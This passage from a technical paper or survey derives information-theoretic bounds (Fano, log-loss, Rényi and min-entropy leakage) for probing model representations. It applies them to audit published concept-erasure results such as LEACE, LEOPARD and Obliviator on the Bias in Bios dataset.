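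Prasad also derives a sequence of bounds that starts from −log2(1−e*), the smoother bound from an earlier section. If p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ … are the sorted posteriors at each value of R, the first improvement adds the average of (1−p₁)(p₁−p₂) to the error inside the logarithm. The second also adds the average of (1−p₁−p₂)(p₂−p₃), and later ones continue the pattern.

If the posterior is always (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the starting bound on H(C|R) is 1 bit. The first improvement raises it to −log2 0.4 = 1.322 bits and the second to −log2 0.38 = 1.396 bits. The true entropy is 1.485 bits. With three labels, the second improvement is the last, and the bound it gives is minus the logarithm of the probability that a label drawn at random from the posterior is correct.

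Prasad compared these bounds on a simulated detector that had to identify one of 32 equally likely combinations of direction and light spectrum. The two versions of the upper bound based only on the Bayes error were almost indistinguishable, and the first two improvements tightened them significantly. Averaging the smallest entropy possible given the two largest posteriors at each observation produced a very tight upper bound when the signal was moderate or strong, but was no better than the second improvement when the signal was much weaker. The lower bounds on information also improved considerably but remained well below the exact value.

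The lower bound works with any probe's first and second guesses, because the ranking is computed from R. The upper bounds require the true posteriors, and a probe's confidence scores cannot replace them, as an earlier section showed.

### Merged classes

Merging similar labels gives fewer classes and more examples of each. Let G be the merged label, for instance whether a profession is medical or artistic. Since C determines G, the information splits into two parts:

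I(C;R) = I(G;R) + I(C;R|G).

A lower bound for the merged label is therefore also a lower bound for the original one, and it can be higher than the bound computed from the original label directly. Suppose that in the four-profession example R determines the group but carries no information about the profession within it. The best accuracy is then 50%, and the Fano bound for four classes is only 0.21 bits. A probe for the merged label makes no mistakes, so its bound is the full 1 bit. As with the lists of common confusions, the grouping must be fixed before looking at the test set.

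A probe trained on merged labels cannot measure information that distinguishes labels within a group. Suppose that after an edit, R shows only whether the label is in the pair physician and painter or the pair nurse and photographer. R still carries 1 bit about the profession, but the best probe for medical versus artistic professions performs at chance. An upper bound on I(G;R) gives an upper bound on I(C;R) only after adding H(C|G), the entropy within the groups, which is 1 bit here.

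### One-versus-rest and pairwise probes

A one-versus-rest probe predicts a yes-or-no label for one class, such as whether the person is a surgeon. Each label is a function of C, so the largest of the probes' lower bounds is a valid lower bound on I(C;R), but their sum is not. For example, if R determines the profession exactly and there are 28 balanced professions, R holds 0.222 bits about each yes-or-no label. These add up to 6.22 bits, which is more than the profession's entropy of 4.81 bits.

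The sum of the information about the separate labels is, however, an upper bound on I(C;R). The sum minus I(C;R) equals M−1 times a relative entropy, which cannot be negative. Upper bounds for all the yes-or-no labels therefore add up to an upper bound for the concept, provided that each uses the Bayes error of its own label.

One-versus-rest accuracy can hide almost all the information about a concept, because every yes-or-no label is imbalanced. Suppose R narrows each input to two equally likely professions out of 28, using all pairs equally often. When "surgeon" is one of the two, its probability is 50%, so no probe for it can beat always answering "no", which is right 96.4% of the time, and the same is true for the other 27 professions. Yet R holds 3.81 of the 4.81 bits of information about profession, and a single 28-way probe could reach 50% accuracy, against 3.6% by chance. Even knowing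 exactly how much information R holds about each yes-or-no label would only show that the total is between 0.15 bits, the value for each label, and 4.22 bits, the sum over all 28.

Pairwise probes, which each distinguish two classes, give another way to derive the lower bound. Sason and Verdú prove that the Bayes error for all M classes is at most the sum of the pairwise Bayes errors, each weighted by the combined frequency of its two classes. The proof uses the fact that one minus the largest posterior is at most the sum, over all pairs of labels, of the smaller posterior in each pair.

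With M balanced classes, the Bayes error is at most M−1 times the average pairwise error. If the 378 pairwise probes for 28 professions have an average error of 1%, the 28-way Bayes error is at most 27%, so by the Fano bound the representation holds at least 2.68 bits about profession. At an average pairwise error of 4%, this limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees any information. A direct 28-way probe avoids the loss from combining pairwise errors, and its confusion matrix also shows which pairs are hard to separate.

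## Scoring leakage by log-loss, Rényi entropy or error reduction

Most probes output a probability for every label, but the bounds in earlier sections use only the probe's guesses or its ranking of the labels. Log-loss uses the probabilities and gives a lower bound on I(C;R) without Fano's inequality.

### The log-loss bound

Let p(c|r) be the true posterior and q(c|r) the probability that the probe gives to label c when R = r. The probe's expected log-loss L is the average of −log2 q(C|R). For every label and every r,

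−log2 q(c|r) = −log2 p(c|r) + log2(p(c|r)/q(c|r)).

Averaged over labels and representations, the first term on the right is H(C|R). The second is the average relative entropy between the true posterior and the probe's output, written D here. So L = H(C|R) + D, and

I(C;R) = H(C) − L + D ≥ H(C) − L.

D is never negative and is zero only if the probe outputs the true posterior. Pimentel and colleagues derived this bound for probing in 2020. Their advice to use the best available probe follows from it, if "best" means the lowest log-loss on new data.

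The Fano bound is a special case of the log-loss bound. If a probe's guess gets probability 1 − e and each of the other labels gets e/(M−1), the log-loss is h(e) + e·log2(M−1), the expression in Fano's inequality. If the probabilities are instead the frequencies of the true labels in the guess's column of the confusion matrix, the log-loss is H(C|Ĉ) and the bound becomes I(C;Ĉ). In both cases the probabilities depend only on the guess, so a probe that is surer of some inputs than of others can achieve a lower log-loss.

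Suppose R reveals a balanced binary label on half of the inputs and holds no information about it on the rest. A probe assigns the correct label a probability of 99% on the first half and 50% on the second. Its log-loss is 0.507 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.493 bits on the information R holds about the label. The true value is 0.5 bits. The probe's accuracy is 75%, so the Fano bound is only 0.189 bits. For the 90/10 label in an earlier section, where the Fano bound was zero, a good probe's log-loss could establish nearly all of the 0.269 bits.

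Machine-learning libraries usually report log-loss in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. A loss of 0.50 nats is 0.72 bits. Subtracting the unconverted figure from a 1-bit label entropy would give a lower bound of 0.50 bits instead of the correct 0.28.

### Overconfident probes and recalibration

The log-loss bound can also be much worse than the Fano bound. Suppose a probe for a balanced binary label is right on 80% of inputs but always reports 99% confidence. Each correct guess costs 0.0145 bits and each mistake costs 6.64 bits, so

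L = 0.8 × 0.0145 + 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.340 bits,

and the bound is −0.340 bits. The Fano bound from the same guesses is 0.278 bits. At this accuracy, any constant confidence above about 96% makes the log-loss bound negative.

Recalibration fixes this case completely. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides the probe's log-odds by a constant chosen on validation data. Here, dividing by 3.3 lowers the confidence from 99% to 80%. The log-loss falls to 0.722 bits, and the bound rises to 0.278 bits, matching Fano's bound.

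To see what recalibration can and cannot recover, let S be the full set of probabilities that the probe outputs. The log-loss has three parts:

L = H(C|R) + I(C;R|S) + the average relative entropy between P(C|S) and S.

The last part measures miscalibration, and perfect recalibration removes it. The log-loss bound then equals I(C;S), which is at least I(C;Ĉ) and therefore at least the Fano bound. The middle part is the information lost when the probe computes S from R, and adjusting the outputs cannot restore it. Recalibration is imperfect in practice, so it is worth computing both the log-loss and Fano bounds on validation data, then using whichever is larger there on the test set.

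A single confident mistake can also dominate the average log-loss on a finite test set. Assigning the true label a probability of one in a million gives a loss of 19.9 bits, which adds 0.01 bits to the average over 2,000 items, as much as the entire Fano bound at 56% accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality needs losses within a fixed range, which requires clipping the probabilities before testing. For a binary label, clipping to between 1% and 99% gives a margin of 0.18 bits on 2,000 items, and clipping to between 45% and 55% gives 0.008 bits. The narrower range suits probes after an erasure, when confident predictions are rarely justified.

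Two shortcuts look similar to the log-loss bound but are invalid. One replaces the log-loss with the average entropy of the probe's outputs, which would give 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits for the overconfident probe. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, work through a case in which two variables are independent but the predictor assigns too much probability to matching labels, two thirds when there are two classes. Using the entropy of its outputs gives an estimate of 0.082 bits for the information one variable carries about the other, while the log-loss bound is −0.085 bits. The true value is zero, so only the log-loss figure is a valid lower bound.

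The other shortcut replaces H(C) with the log-loss of a baseline model that doesn't see R. Suppose the baseline for a 90/10 label always outputs 50/50, which gives a log-loss of 1 bit. A probe that ignores R and always outputs 90/10 has a log-loss of 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, even though the probe uses no information from R. Computing H(C) directly from the label frequencies avoids this problem.

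### Two uses in probing

Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes, chose the one with the lowest validation log-loss and reported its test log-loss. For English, the tags had 3.61 bits of entropy and the probe on BERT's representations had a log-loss of 0.23 bits, so the representations carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. fastText word vectors, which ignore context, gave a lower bound of 3.22 bits.

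In Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. By the paper's argument, the true difference can't be negative, because BERT's vectors identify the word. But the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the true difference, and the Turkish result only means that the probe on BERT had the larger D.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses log-loss for a label with far too many values for an ordinary classifier. Each image contains 18 objects, all with different combinations of eight possible colours and eight possible shapes, and the label records which of the 64 combinations are present. The researchers train a separate probe for each combination, give it the correct answers for the combinations before it, and add up the log-losses. The warning in an earlier section against giving a probe extra inputs doesn't apply here,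 because the chain rule accounts for them and makes the sum an upper bound on the entropy of the whole label given the representation.

The label has 39.9 bits of entropy on Huang and colleagues' test set. For the summary vector of DINOv2-Large, an image model, linear probes give a lower bound of 5.7 bits of information about the label, quadratic probes 17.9 and deep networks 19.4. They conclude that the vector encodes less than half of the information, on the stated assumption that the deep networks are close to the best possible probes. Without that assumption, the result shows only that the vector encodes at least 48.5%. A probe applied to the model's vectors for all parts of the image gives a lower bound of 36.8 bits.

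They also subtract one log-loss estimate from another to estimate how much the representation reveals about the objects beyond what colours and shapes are present. The estimate is 0.3 bits with linear object probes and 13.9 bits with deep networks. As with BERT and fastText, it could be too high or too low.

### When bits and error disagree

For some threats, bits are the wrong unit. Here are two representations of a balanced binary label, one equally reliable on every input and the other the half-revealed label from above:

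| | Equally reliable everywhere | Half revealed, half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Information, bits | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| Inputs on which the label is certain | 0% | 50% |
| Best accuracy from two independent observations | 80% | 87.5% |

Accuracy is the right measure when an adversary has to guess everyone's gender once and all mistakes are equally bad. This adversary does better with the first representation. An adversary who can pick targets does better with the second, because it lets them guess the gender of half the people without error.

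The second representation is also worse for privacy if the adversary has two texts by the same person, with independent signals about the label. Under the first representation, the second text's signal either agrees with the first text's or produces a tie, so accuracy stays at 80%. Under the second representation, the label stays hidden after both texts only a quarter of the time. As the number of texts grows, the error and the conditional entropy shrink at the same exponential rate, according to a result by Kanaya and Han that Sason and Verdú cite. Each additional text eventually multiplies both by about 0.8 under the first representation and 0.5 under the second.

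The two diagnostic tests in the first section are published examples of such reversals. Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister (2014) give two more in *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information*. In the first, the labels are balanced, and a feature with 25% error carries 0.311 bits while one with 20% error carries 0.296. In the second, the labels are split 90/10. One feature classifies every common case correctly but misses half of the rare ones, so it has 5% error, and it carries 0.186 bits. The other catches every rare case but flags a fifth of the common ones, so it has 18% error, yet it carries 0.206 bits.

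They give the second feature's Bayes error as 18%, but this is the error from always trusting the feature. When the feature signals the rare class, the common class is still more likely (18% of all inputs against 10%), so the MAP rule ignores the feature and has an error of 10%. The reversal remains, and the second feature is another case of information that accuracy does not reflect at all.

When there are many possible values, mutual information and the chance of a correct guess can rank leaks very differently. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two programs that leak a uniformly random 64-bit secret. The first outputs the secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the secret's last nine bits. By mutual information, the second leaks slightly more, 9 bits against 8.17. But an observer can guess the whole secret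 one time in eight from the first program's output, and only one time in 2^55 from the second's.

*Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) distinguishes these threats by the questions an attacker can ask. Bayes risk, the security term for the Bayes error, suits an attacker who can ask once whether the secret has a particular value. Shannon entropy suits one who can repeatedly ask whether the secret is in some set of values. Guessing entropy, the average number of tries needed, suits one who has to try values one by one. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) cites a proof by Massey that Shannon entropy can be arbitrarily close to zero while guessing entropy stays constant, so Shannon entropy can't replace guessing entropy.

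### Arimoto–Rényi conditional entropy

Shannon entropy belongs to a family of measures that Alfréd Rényi introduced, with a parameter α called the order:

H_α(C) = (1/(1−α))·log2 Σ P(c)^α.

As the order α approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. Higher orders put more weight on the most probable labels. At infinite order, only the largest probability matters, and the result is the min-entropy, H∞(C) = −log2 max P(c).

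Conditional Rényi entropy needs a careful definition, because averaging the Rényi entropies of the posteriors, as one does for Shannon entropy, can make uncertainty rise when someone learns something. Suppose label A has a frequency of one half and eight other labels share the rest equally. The min-entropy is 1 bit. If R reveals whether the label is A, the min-entropy of the posterior is zero half of the time and log2 8 = 3 bits the other half, so the average rises to 1.5 bits.

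Suguru Arimoto's definition avoids this by averaging before taking the logarithm:

H_α(C|R) = (α/(1−α))·log2 E[(Σ P(c|R)^α)^(1/α)].

At infinite order, the expression inside the average is the largest posterior probability, so

H∞(C|R) = −log2(1−e*), or e* = 1 − 2^(−H∞(C|R)).

In the example with nine labels, this gives 0.83 bits, below the original 1 bit. e* and H∞(C|R) determine each other exactly, whereas Shannon conditional entropy only limits the error to a range. The "smoother bound" in the section on upper bounds, H(C|R) ≥ −log2(1−e*), therefore means that Shannon conditional entropy is never below the infinite-order one. Sason and Verdú prove more generally that H_α(C|R) never increases as the order α rises.

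They also extend the Fano and Kovalevsky bounds to every order, and test them on the magic-square example from the section on upper bounds. The Bayes error there is 0.4667, and the conditional entropy of each order confines it to these ranges:

| | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order 10 | Order 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the error | 0.6061 | 0.4994 | 0.4699 |
| Lower limit on the error | 0.4013 | 0.4640 | 0.4667 |

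The range doesn't always narrow steadily as the order increases. In another of their examples, with two labels, the limits are not monotonic in the order. Both limits always converge to the true error as the order goes to infinity.

Probing uses the error to bound the entropy, and these bounds also tighten at higher orders. As the error approaches zero, the largest possible H_α(C|R) is 1.71 times the smallest at order 2 and 1.08 times at order 10, while at order 1 the ratio grows without limit. The bounds tighten because a high-order entropy depends on little besides the error, so even a precise value does little to determine how many Shannon bits of uncertainty about the concept remain.

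Bits of different orders aren't interchangeable either. Security researchers measure leakage of order α as the drop from H_α(C) to H_α(C|R). *What can Information Guess?* (2024) uses this measure for cryptographic devices whose protections leave only small leaks. For a balanced binary label and a best accuracy of 55%, the leakage is at least 0.007 bits at order 1, at least 0.062 at order 10, and exactly 0.138 at infinite order. A report that gives a Rényi figure should therefore state the order, and also the definition, since several exist. *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) compares two programs, one of which intuitively leaks much more. Under the definition it uses, that program scores higher at order 0, the two score about the same at order 1, and the ranking reverses at infinite order.

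### Min-entropy leakage and error reduction

Smith proposes min-entropy as the basis for measuring leakage when the threat is a single guess. The leakage is H∞(C) − H∞(C|R), which is the logarithm of a ratio of accuracies:

min-entropy leakage = log2((1−e*)/(1−e_maj)),

where e_maj is the majority error. Each bit of leakage doubles the chance of guessing correctly. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls the ratio itself multiplicative leakage and sets it beside additive leakage, the difference between the two accuracies. Additive leakage is the gap over the majority baseline that erasure papers such as *MANCE* report, except that they use a trained probe instead of the best possible classifier.

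Error reduction instead compares the errors:

error reduction = 1 − e*/e_maj.

It is the share of the majority guess's mistakes that R makes avoidable. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, study the ratio e*/e_maj and note that it behaves very differently from multiplicative leakage, despite the similar formulas. If accuracy on a 90/10 label rises from 90% to 99%, the error reduction is 90% but the min-entropy leakage is only 0.14 bits. (Their term for e_maj is "random guessing error", as it is in *F-BLEAU* (2019), which estimates leakage with machine learning. Readers from other fields could easily take it to mean guessing uniformly at random.)

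The next table applies three measures to representations from this section and earlier ones, together with two new representations of the 28 balanced professions:

| Representation | Majority accuracy | Best accuracy | Information, bits | Min-entropy leakage, bits | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced binary, equally reliable | 50% | 80% | 0.278 | 0.678 | 60% |
| Balanced binary, half revealed | 50% | 75% | 0.500 | 0.585 | 50% |
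| The 90/10 example | 90% | 90% | 0.269 | 0 | 0% |
| 28 professions, shows only whether "surgeon" | 3.6% | 7.1% | 0.222 | 1.000 | 3.7% |
| 28 professions, shows which half of the list | 3.6% | 7.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.7% |
| 28 professions, narrowed to ten | 3.6% | 10% | 1.485 | 1.485 | 6.7% |

For a single concept with fixed class frequencies, min-entropy leakage and error reduction always rank representations in the same order as accuracy, so reporting both adds nothing to that comparison. The two measures differ across concepts because, when there are many classes, a small absolute gain in accuracy looks large in min-entropy leakage and small in error reduction.

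Both measures can give two representations the same score even when one reveals more bits than the other. For example, a representation that shows only whether someone is a surgeon fully identifies surgeons but reveals little about anyone else. Another that shows which half of the list contains the person's profession reveals something about everyone. Each doubles the accuracy of a single guess. This example is adapted from *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs*, which compares a program that only checks whether the secret equals one value with a program that always leaks one bit.

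For a balanced binary label, the error reduction is 1 − 2e*, which is also the Hellman–Raviv upper bound in bits. An error reduction of 60% therefore means that R carries at most 0.6 bits about the label. This relation fails when the label frequencies are unequal, as the 90/10 row shows.

Error reduction has a worst case that doesn't depend on the class frequencies. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that, for a fixed distribution of R within each class, error reduction is greatest when only the two most distinguishable labels occur and are equally frequent. It then equals twice the best accuracy on that pair, minus one. If the best possible classifier for the most separable pair of professions is 80% accurate, no mixture of professions allows an error reduction above 60%. Multiplicative leakage is instead greatest when all labels are equally frequent. The worst-case error reduction is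 useful if an adversary may apply the representations to an unknown population, or if an average over 28 professions would hide one badly protected pair.

All of these formulas use the Bayes error. Replacing it with a trained probe's error gives lower bounds on the true values of min-entropy leakage, error reduction and the worst-case figure from pairwise probes.

Huang and colleagues' results show that the choice of measure can greatly change how good a probe looks. Their linear probes remove 37.4% of the majority guess's errors but establish only 14.3% of the label's bits. For the deep networks, the figures are 64.4% and 48.5%. Part of the gap may arise because each probe receives the correct earlier answers. The 64 yes-or-no answers would have about 55 bits of entropy if they were independent, but their joint entropy is 39.9 bits, so they partly predict one another. A probe could therefore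 beat the majority guess without using the image, and the error reduction would include that gain even though it didn't come from the representation. The figure in bits excludes the gain because it is calculated from the joint entropy.

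## Applying the bounds to published concept-erasure results

Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web, is a standard test for concept erasure. Each biography has a gender label and one of 28 professions. Researchers use a language model, often BERT, to turn each biography into a vector, and edit the vectors to remove gender. They then train new probes to predict both labels from the edited vectors. Ideally, gender accuracy falls to the majority baseline of about 54%, while profession accuracy stays near its original 80%.

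### Four erasers

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Its method rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance, projects out the directions along which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. For gender, this removes one dimension from BERT's 768-dimensional representation. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

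In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD, which learns a projection onto fewer dimensions that makes the whole distribution of vectors, not just the mean, as similar as possible for men and women. A cascaded version applies LEACE first. They used 399,423 biographies, 25% of them for testing, and averaged the accuracy of neural-network probes over five runs. They tested the original vectors, LEACE, LEOPARD and two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, in the same way.

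*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that passes the vectors through a series of small networks. Each network reduces HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence on gender, and is meant to preserve everything else.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder. The encoder compresses each vector into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the vector from the code and the gender label. The code doesn't need to contain gender, because the decoder gets it separately, and an HSIC penalty reduces the code's dependence on gender. With the penalty they selected, gender accuracy was 54.67% and profession accuracy 72.29%. They also probed the erased biographies with a four-layer network, a support vector machine (SVM) and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

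### The audit

The table converts these gender accuracies into bits. With two labels, the Fano and fixed-prior bounds are equal, so they share a column. Each upper bound in the last column holds only if no classifier could be more accurate than the probe.

| Representation | H(C), bits | Majority error | Probe error | 95% limit on error | Fano and fixed-prior lower bound, bits | Conditional upper bound, bits |
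|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before erasure | 0.9965 | 46.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.917 | 0.992 |
| LEACE | 0.9965 | 46.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.867 | 0.976 |
| FaRM | 0.9965 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.017 | 0.180 |
| KRaM | 0.9965 | 46.5% | 43.6% | 44.0% | 0.007 | 0.132 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 0.9965 | 46.5% | 44.1% | 44.5% | 0.005 | 0.122 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 0.9965 | 46.5% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 0.0004 | 0.086 |
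| Simai and colleagues, four-layer network | 0.9960 | 46.3% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 0.003 | Ruled out |
| Simai and colleagues, SVM | 0.9960 | 46.3% | 45.7% | 46.3% | 0 | Ruled out |
| Simai and colleagues, nearest neighbour | 0.9960 | 46.3% | 43.2% | 43.8% | 0.007 | 0.144 |

The first six rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. Their test set has about 99,856 biographies, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.39 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality also covers the average error of five probes. Because binary entropy is concave, the resulting bound applies to the average information over the five runs. The conditional upper bounds subtract the same margin from the measured error.

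Simai and colleagues don't give a test size, so the last three rows assume the same size as the earlier rows. They trained the eraser with five random seeds, kept the best score from several probes of each kind, and reported the seed with the best trade-off between gender and profession accuracy. A Bonferroni correction for up to 75 probes raises the margin to 0.61 points. Choosing the seed this way favours codes with low gender accuracy, so the codes from the other four seeds may carry more information about gender. With only 10,000 test items, the nearest-neighbour bound would fall from 0.007 to 0.003 bits.

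The nearest-neighbour probe beat the other two on the same erased biographies by more than the margins of error. The other two therefore cannot be Bayes-optimal, and the upper bounds that assume they are do not apply.

### Linear and nonlinear probes after LEACE

After LEACE, Saillenfest and Lemberger's neural probe still predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy, so the vectors retained at least 0.867 bits of information about gender. The original vectors held at most 0.9965 bits, the entropy of the gender label, so LEACE removed no more than 0.13 bits.

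In Belrose and colleagues' experiment, logistic regression performed at chance on the same kind of vectors, which gives a lower bound of zero. Together, the two results prove that at least 0.867 bits survive in a form that logistic regression can't use to guess better than chance. Treating the linear probe as Bayes-optimal would have given an upper bound of 0.066 bits, which is 13 times too low.

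Belrose and colleagues claim only linear protection. They conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

A linear probe at chance isn't always evidence that a concept is protected, even against linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that on the data used to fit LEACE, the best logistic regression gives every example the same score by construction. Testing whether the protection generalises therefore requires new data.

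### Gender information in the predicted professions

After cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, the gender probe scored 54.1%, against a majority baseline of 53.5%. The lower bound of 0.0004 bits depends on that baseline. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. give a baseline of 53.7% for Bias in Bios, which lowers the bound to 0.00003 bits. The gender probe alone therefore doesn't establish that any gender information remains.

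LEOPARD is a projection and may leave every biography with its own distinct vector, so the information that remains about the concept could be anywhere from zero to the full 0.9965 bits.

The paper's fairness results give a much better lower bound. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a profession classifier on the 50-dimensional vectors and compared how often it predicted each profession for women and for men. The absolute differences add up to 0.29 over the 28 professions.

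Suppose someone sees only the predicted profession and guesses the gender for which that prediction is more common. If men and women are equally frequent, this guess is right with probability

½ + 0.29/4 = 57.3%.

The profession classifier takes only the erased vector as input, so applying this guess to its prediction gives a valid gender probe. By the Fano bound, the vectors hold at least 0.015 bits about gender at equal frequencies. The earlier inequality between balanced and natural frequencies lowers this bound to 0.014 bits for the actual population. Allowing for sampling error lowers it further to about 0.010 bits, roughly 25 times the lower bound from the gender probe.

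The gender probe may simply have trained for too short a time, since Saillenfest and Lemberger limited it to 20 iterations.

Obliviator's results support the same conclusion. Akbari and colleagues report the average difference per profession instead of the sum: 0.0204 for the original BERT vectors and 0.0147 after erasure. Multiplying by the 28 professions gives sums of 0.57 and 0.41. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report 0.57 for the original vectors, so the two papers measure the same quantity. With a sum of 0.41, someone can guess gender from the predicted profession with 60.3% accuracy when the genders are equally frequent. The erased vectors therefore hold at least about 0.028 bits of information about gender at the natural frequencies, before allowing for sampling error.

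Akbari and colleagues conclude that Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure, because their gender probes end near chance. They also note that the difference in predictions should go to zero if the vectors are independent of gender. If the difference of 0.0147 was measured at the end of the erasure, the vectors are not independent of gender.

For both papers, a table of gender against predicted profession would be more useful than the sum of differences. Readers could use it to calculate directly how much information the predictions hold about gender, which could be well above the Fano bound for a single yes-or-no guess.

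### Description length

Saillenfest and Lemberger also report a minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the gender labels of 100,000 biographies to someone who already has the vectors. No code can average fewer than H(C|R) bits per label, so the description length per label can replace the log-loss in the log-loss bound.

| Representation | Description length, thousand bits | Bits per label | Lower bound, bits | Fano bound from the measured error, bits |
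|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before erasure | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.969 | 0.944 |
| LEACE | 15.7 | 0.157 | 0.839 | 0.890 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 193.5 | 1.935 | None | 0.0013 |
| FaRM | 236.9 | 2.369 | None | 0.019 |

Before erasure, the description length gives a better bound than the error rate. After nonlinear erasure, it gives no bound, because it exceeds the 0.9965 bits per label needed to send the labels without using the vectors. This excess means the probe was confidently wrong too often.

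The paper treats a longer description as a sign of better erasure. By that standard, FaRM beats LEOPARD, although the gender probe was 4.7 points more accurate on FaRM's vectors. In another experiment on GloVe word vectors, reducing cascaded LEOPARD from 50 dimensions to 25 shortened the description from 34.0 to 25.9 thousand bits, although gender accuracy was at chance both times. Once description length exceeds the label's entropy, it mostly measures how badly a probe overfits.

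The most useful figure missing from LEOPARD's gender result is the test log-loss of a recalibrated probe. A good enough probe could raise the lower bound close to the true value, although no probe score would lower the upper bound.

### Different probes on the same erased data

Akbari and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method that erases the concept in a single step. Afterward, their neural probes performed at chance, but an SVM scored around 80%. If that was test accuracy, the representation still held at least 0.27 bits about the concept. Treating the neural probes as Bayes-optimal would have given an upper bound of only 0.07 bits.

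The neural probes did about as well as the SVM once they were retrained on fewer dimensions. The information had been there all along, but the networks had been hard to train. For this reason, Akbari and colleagues report the best of ten probes: three neural networks and seven SVMs. They found that on frozen BERT vectors, every earlier eraser left gender accuracy at least 8 points above the baseline, which corresponds to at least 0.036 bits, compared with 0.007 for KRaM in Saillenfest and Lemberger's test. The two groups ran their own versions of the erasers, so the stronger probes may not explain the whole difference.

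The paper also tests whether a five-layer network can fit its own training data. By the end of the erasure, its training accuracy was close to chance. This is better evidence than low test accuracy, which could be due to overfitting. But it applies only to networks of that kind, and only if training finds a good solution, which it had failed to do in the single-step experiment.

No single kind of probe was best in Simai and colleagues' tests either. Besides the biographies, they used two sets of tweets from the DIAL collection, with dialect as a proxy for race. The table gives each probe's accuracy and, in parentheses, the Fano bound computed from the measured error, without confidence limits.

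| Probe | Gender in biographies | Race, DIAL-Mention | Race, DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% (0.005 bits) | 52.9% (0.002 bits) | 64.1% (0.008 bits) |
| SVM | 54.3% (0.001 bits) | 56.0% (0.010 bits) | 63.8% (0.006 bits) |
| Nearest neighbour | 56.8% (0.009 bits) | 57.3% (0.015 bits) | 62.4% (0 bits) |

On DIAL-Mention, the nearest-neighbour probe's error rate guarantees over six times as much information as the network's, but on DIAL-Sentiment it guarantees none. The network's 1.0-point gain over the majority baseline on DIAL-Sentiment guarantees more information than its 2.8-point gain on DIAL-Mention because DIAL-Sentiment's classes are less balanced.

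Simai and colleagues also tested independence on the tweets without a probe, by comparing the HSIC between codes and race labels with the values they got after shuffling the labels. The test rejected independence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it did so in 13 of 20 samples for DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 for DIAL-Sentiment, when chance alone would produce about one rejection. Some racial information therefore remains in both sets of codes, but HSIC values can't be converted into bits.

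### Gender within each profession

A person's profession is often public, and someone who knows it may be able to learn more about gender from the erased vector. The relevant quantity is I(C;R|W), the information R adds about gender when the profession W is known. It can be large even when I(C;R) is small, because R and W could each carry no information about gender but together determine it, like the two coordinates behind the parity label in an earlier section.

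He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute of each pair as the permitted task and the other as the sensitive label. Information about the sensitive attribute remained within the task classes for every model.

Another experiment used LEACE to try to hide whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. An attacker with only the erased vectors was worse at detecting the tube than one who knew only the diagnosis. Overall accuracy alone might have suggested that the erasure had worked, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

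They report AUROC instead of error rates, so the Fano bound doesn't apply directly. A conversion is possible, however. If no threshold makes the true-positive rate exceed the false-positive rate by more than J, the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1−J)²/2. An AUROC of A therefore guarantees that some threshold has an average error over the two classes of at most

√((1−A)/2).

When the classes are equally frequent, an AUROC of 0.9 guarantees an error of 22.4% or less, so the representation holds at least 0.23 bits about the concept. Applying the same calculation within each diagnosis would give a lower bound on the leakage conditional on diagnosis.

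### Fano's inequality for information that should survive

Simai and colleagues instead use Fano's inequality to guarantee that erasure preserves enough of the other information in a representation. They assume that each original vector X is completely determined by the concept C and a complementary factor U, which is independent of C and contains all the content worth keeping. The code Z should reveal U but not C.

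The argument starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction error:

1. Let ε be the mean squared distance between X and the decoder's reconstruction.
2. Assume that once C is known, U can be calculated from X, and that an error in X grows by at most a factor L in the process. Calculating U from the reconstruction then gives a mean squared error of at most L²ε.
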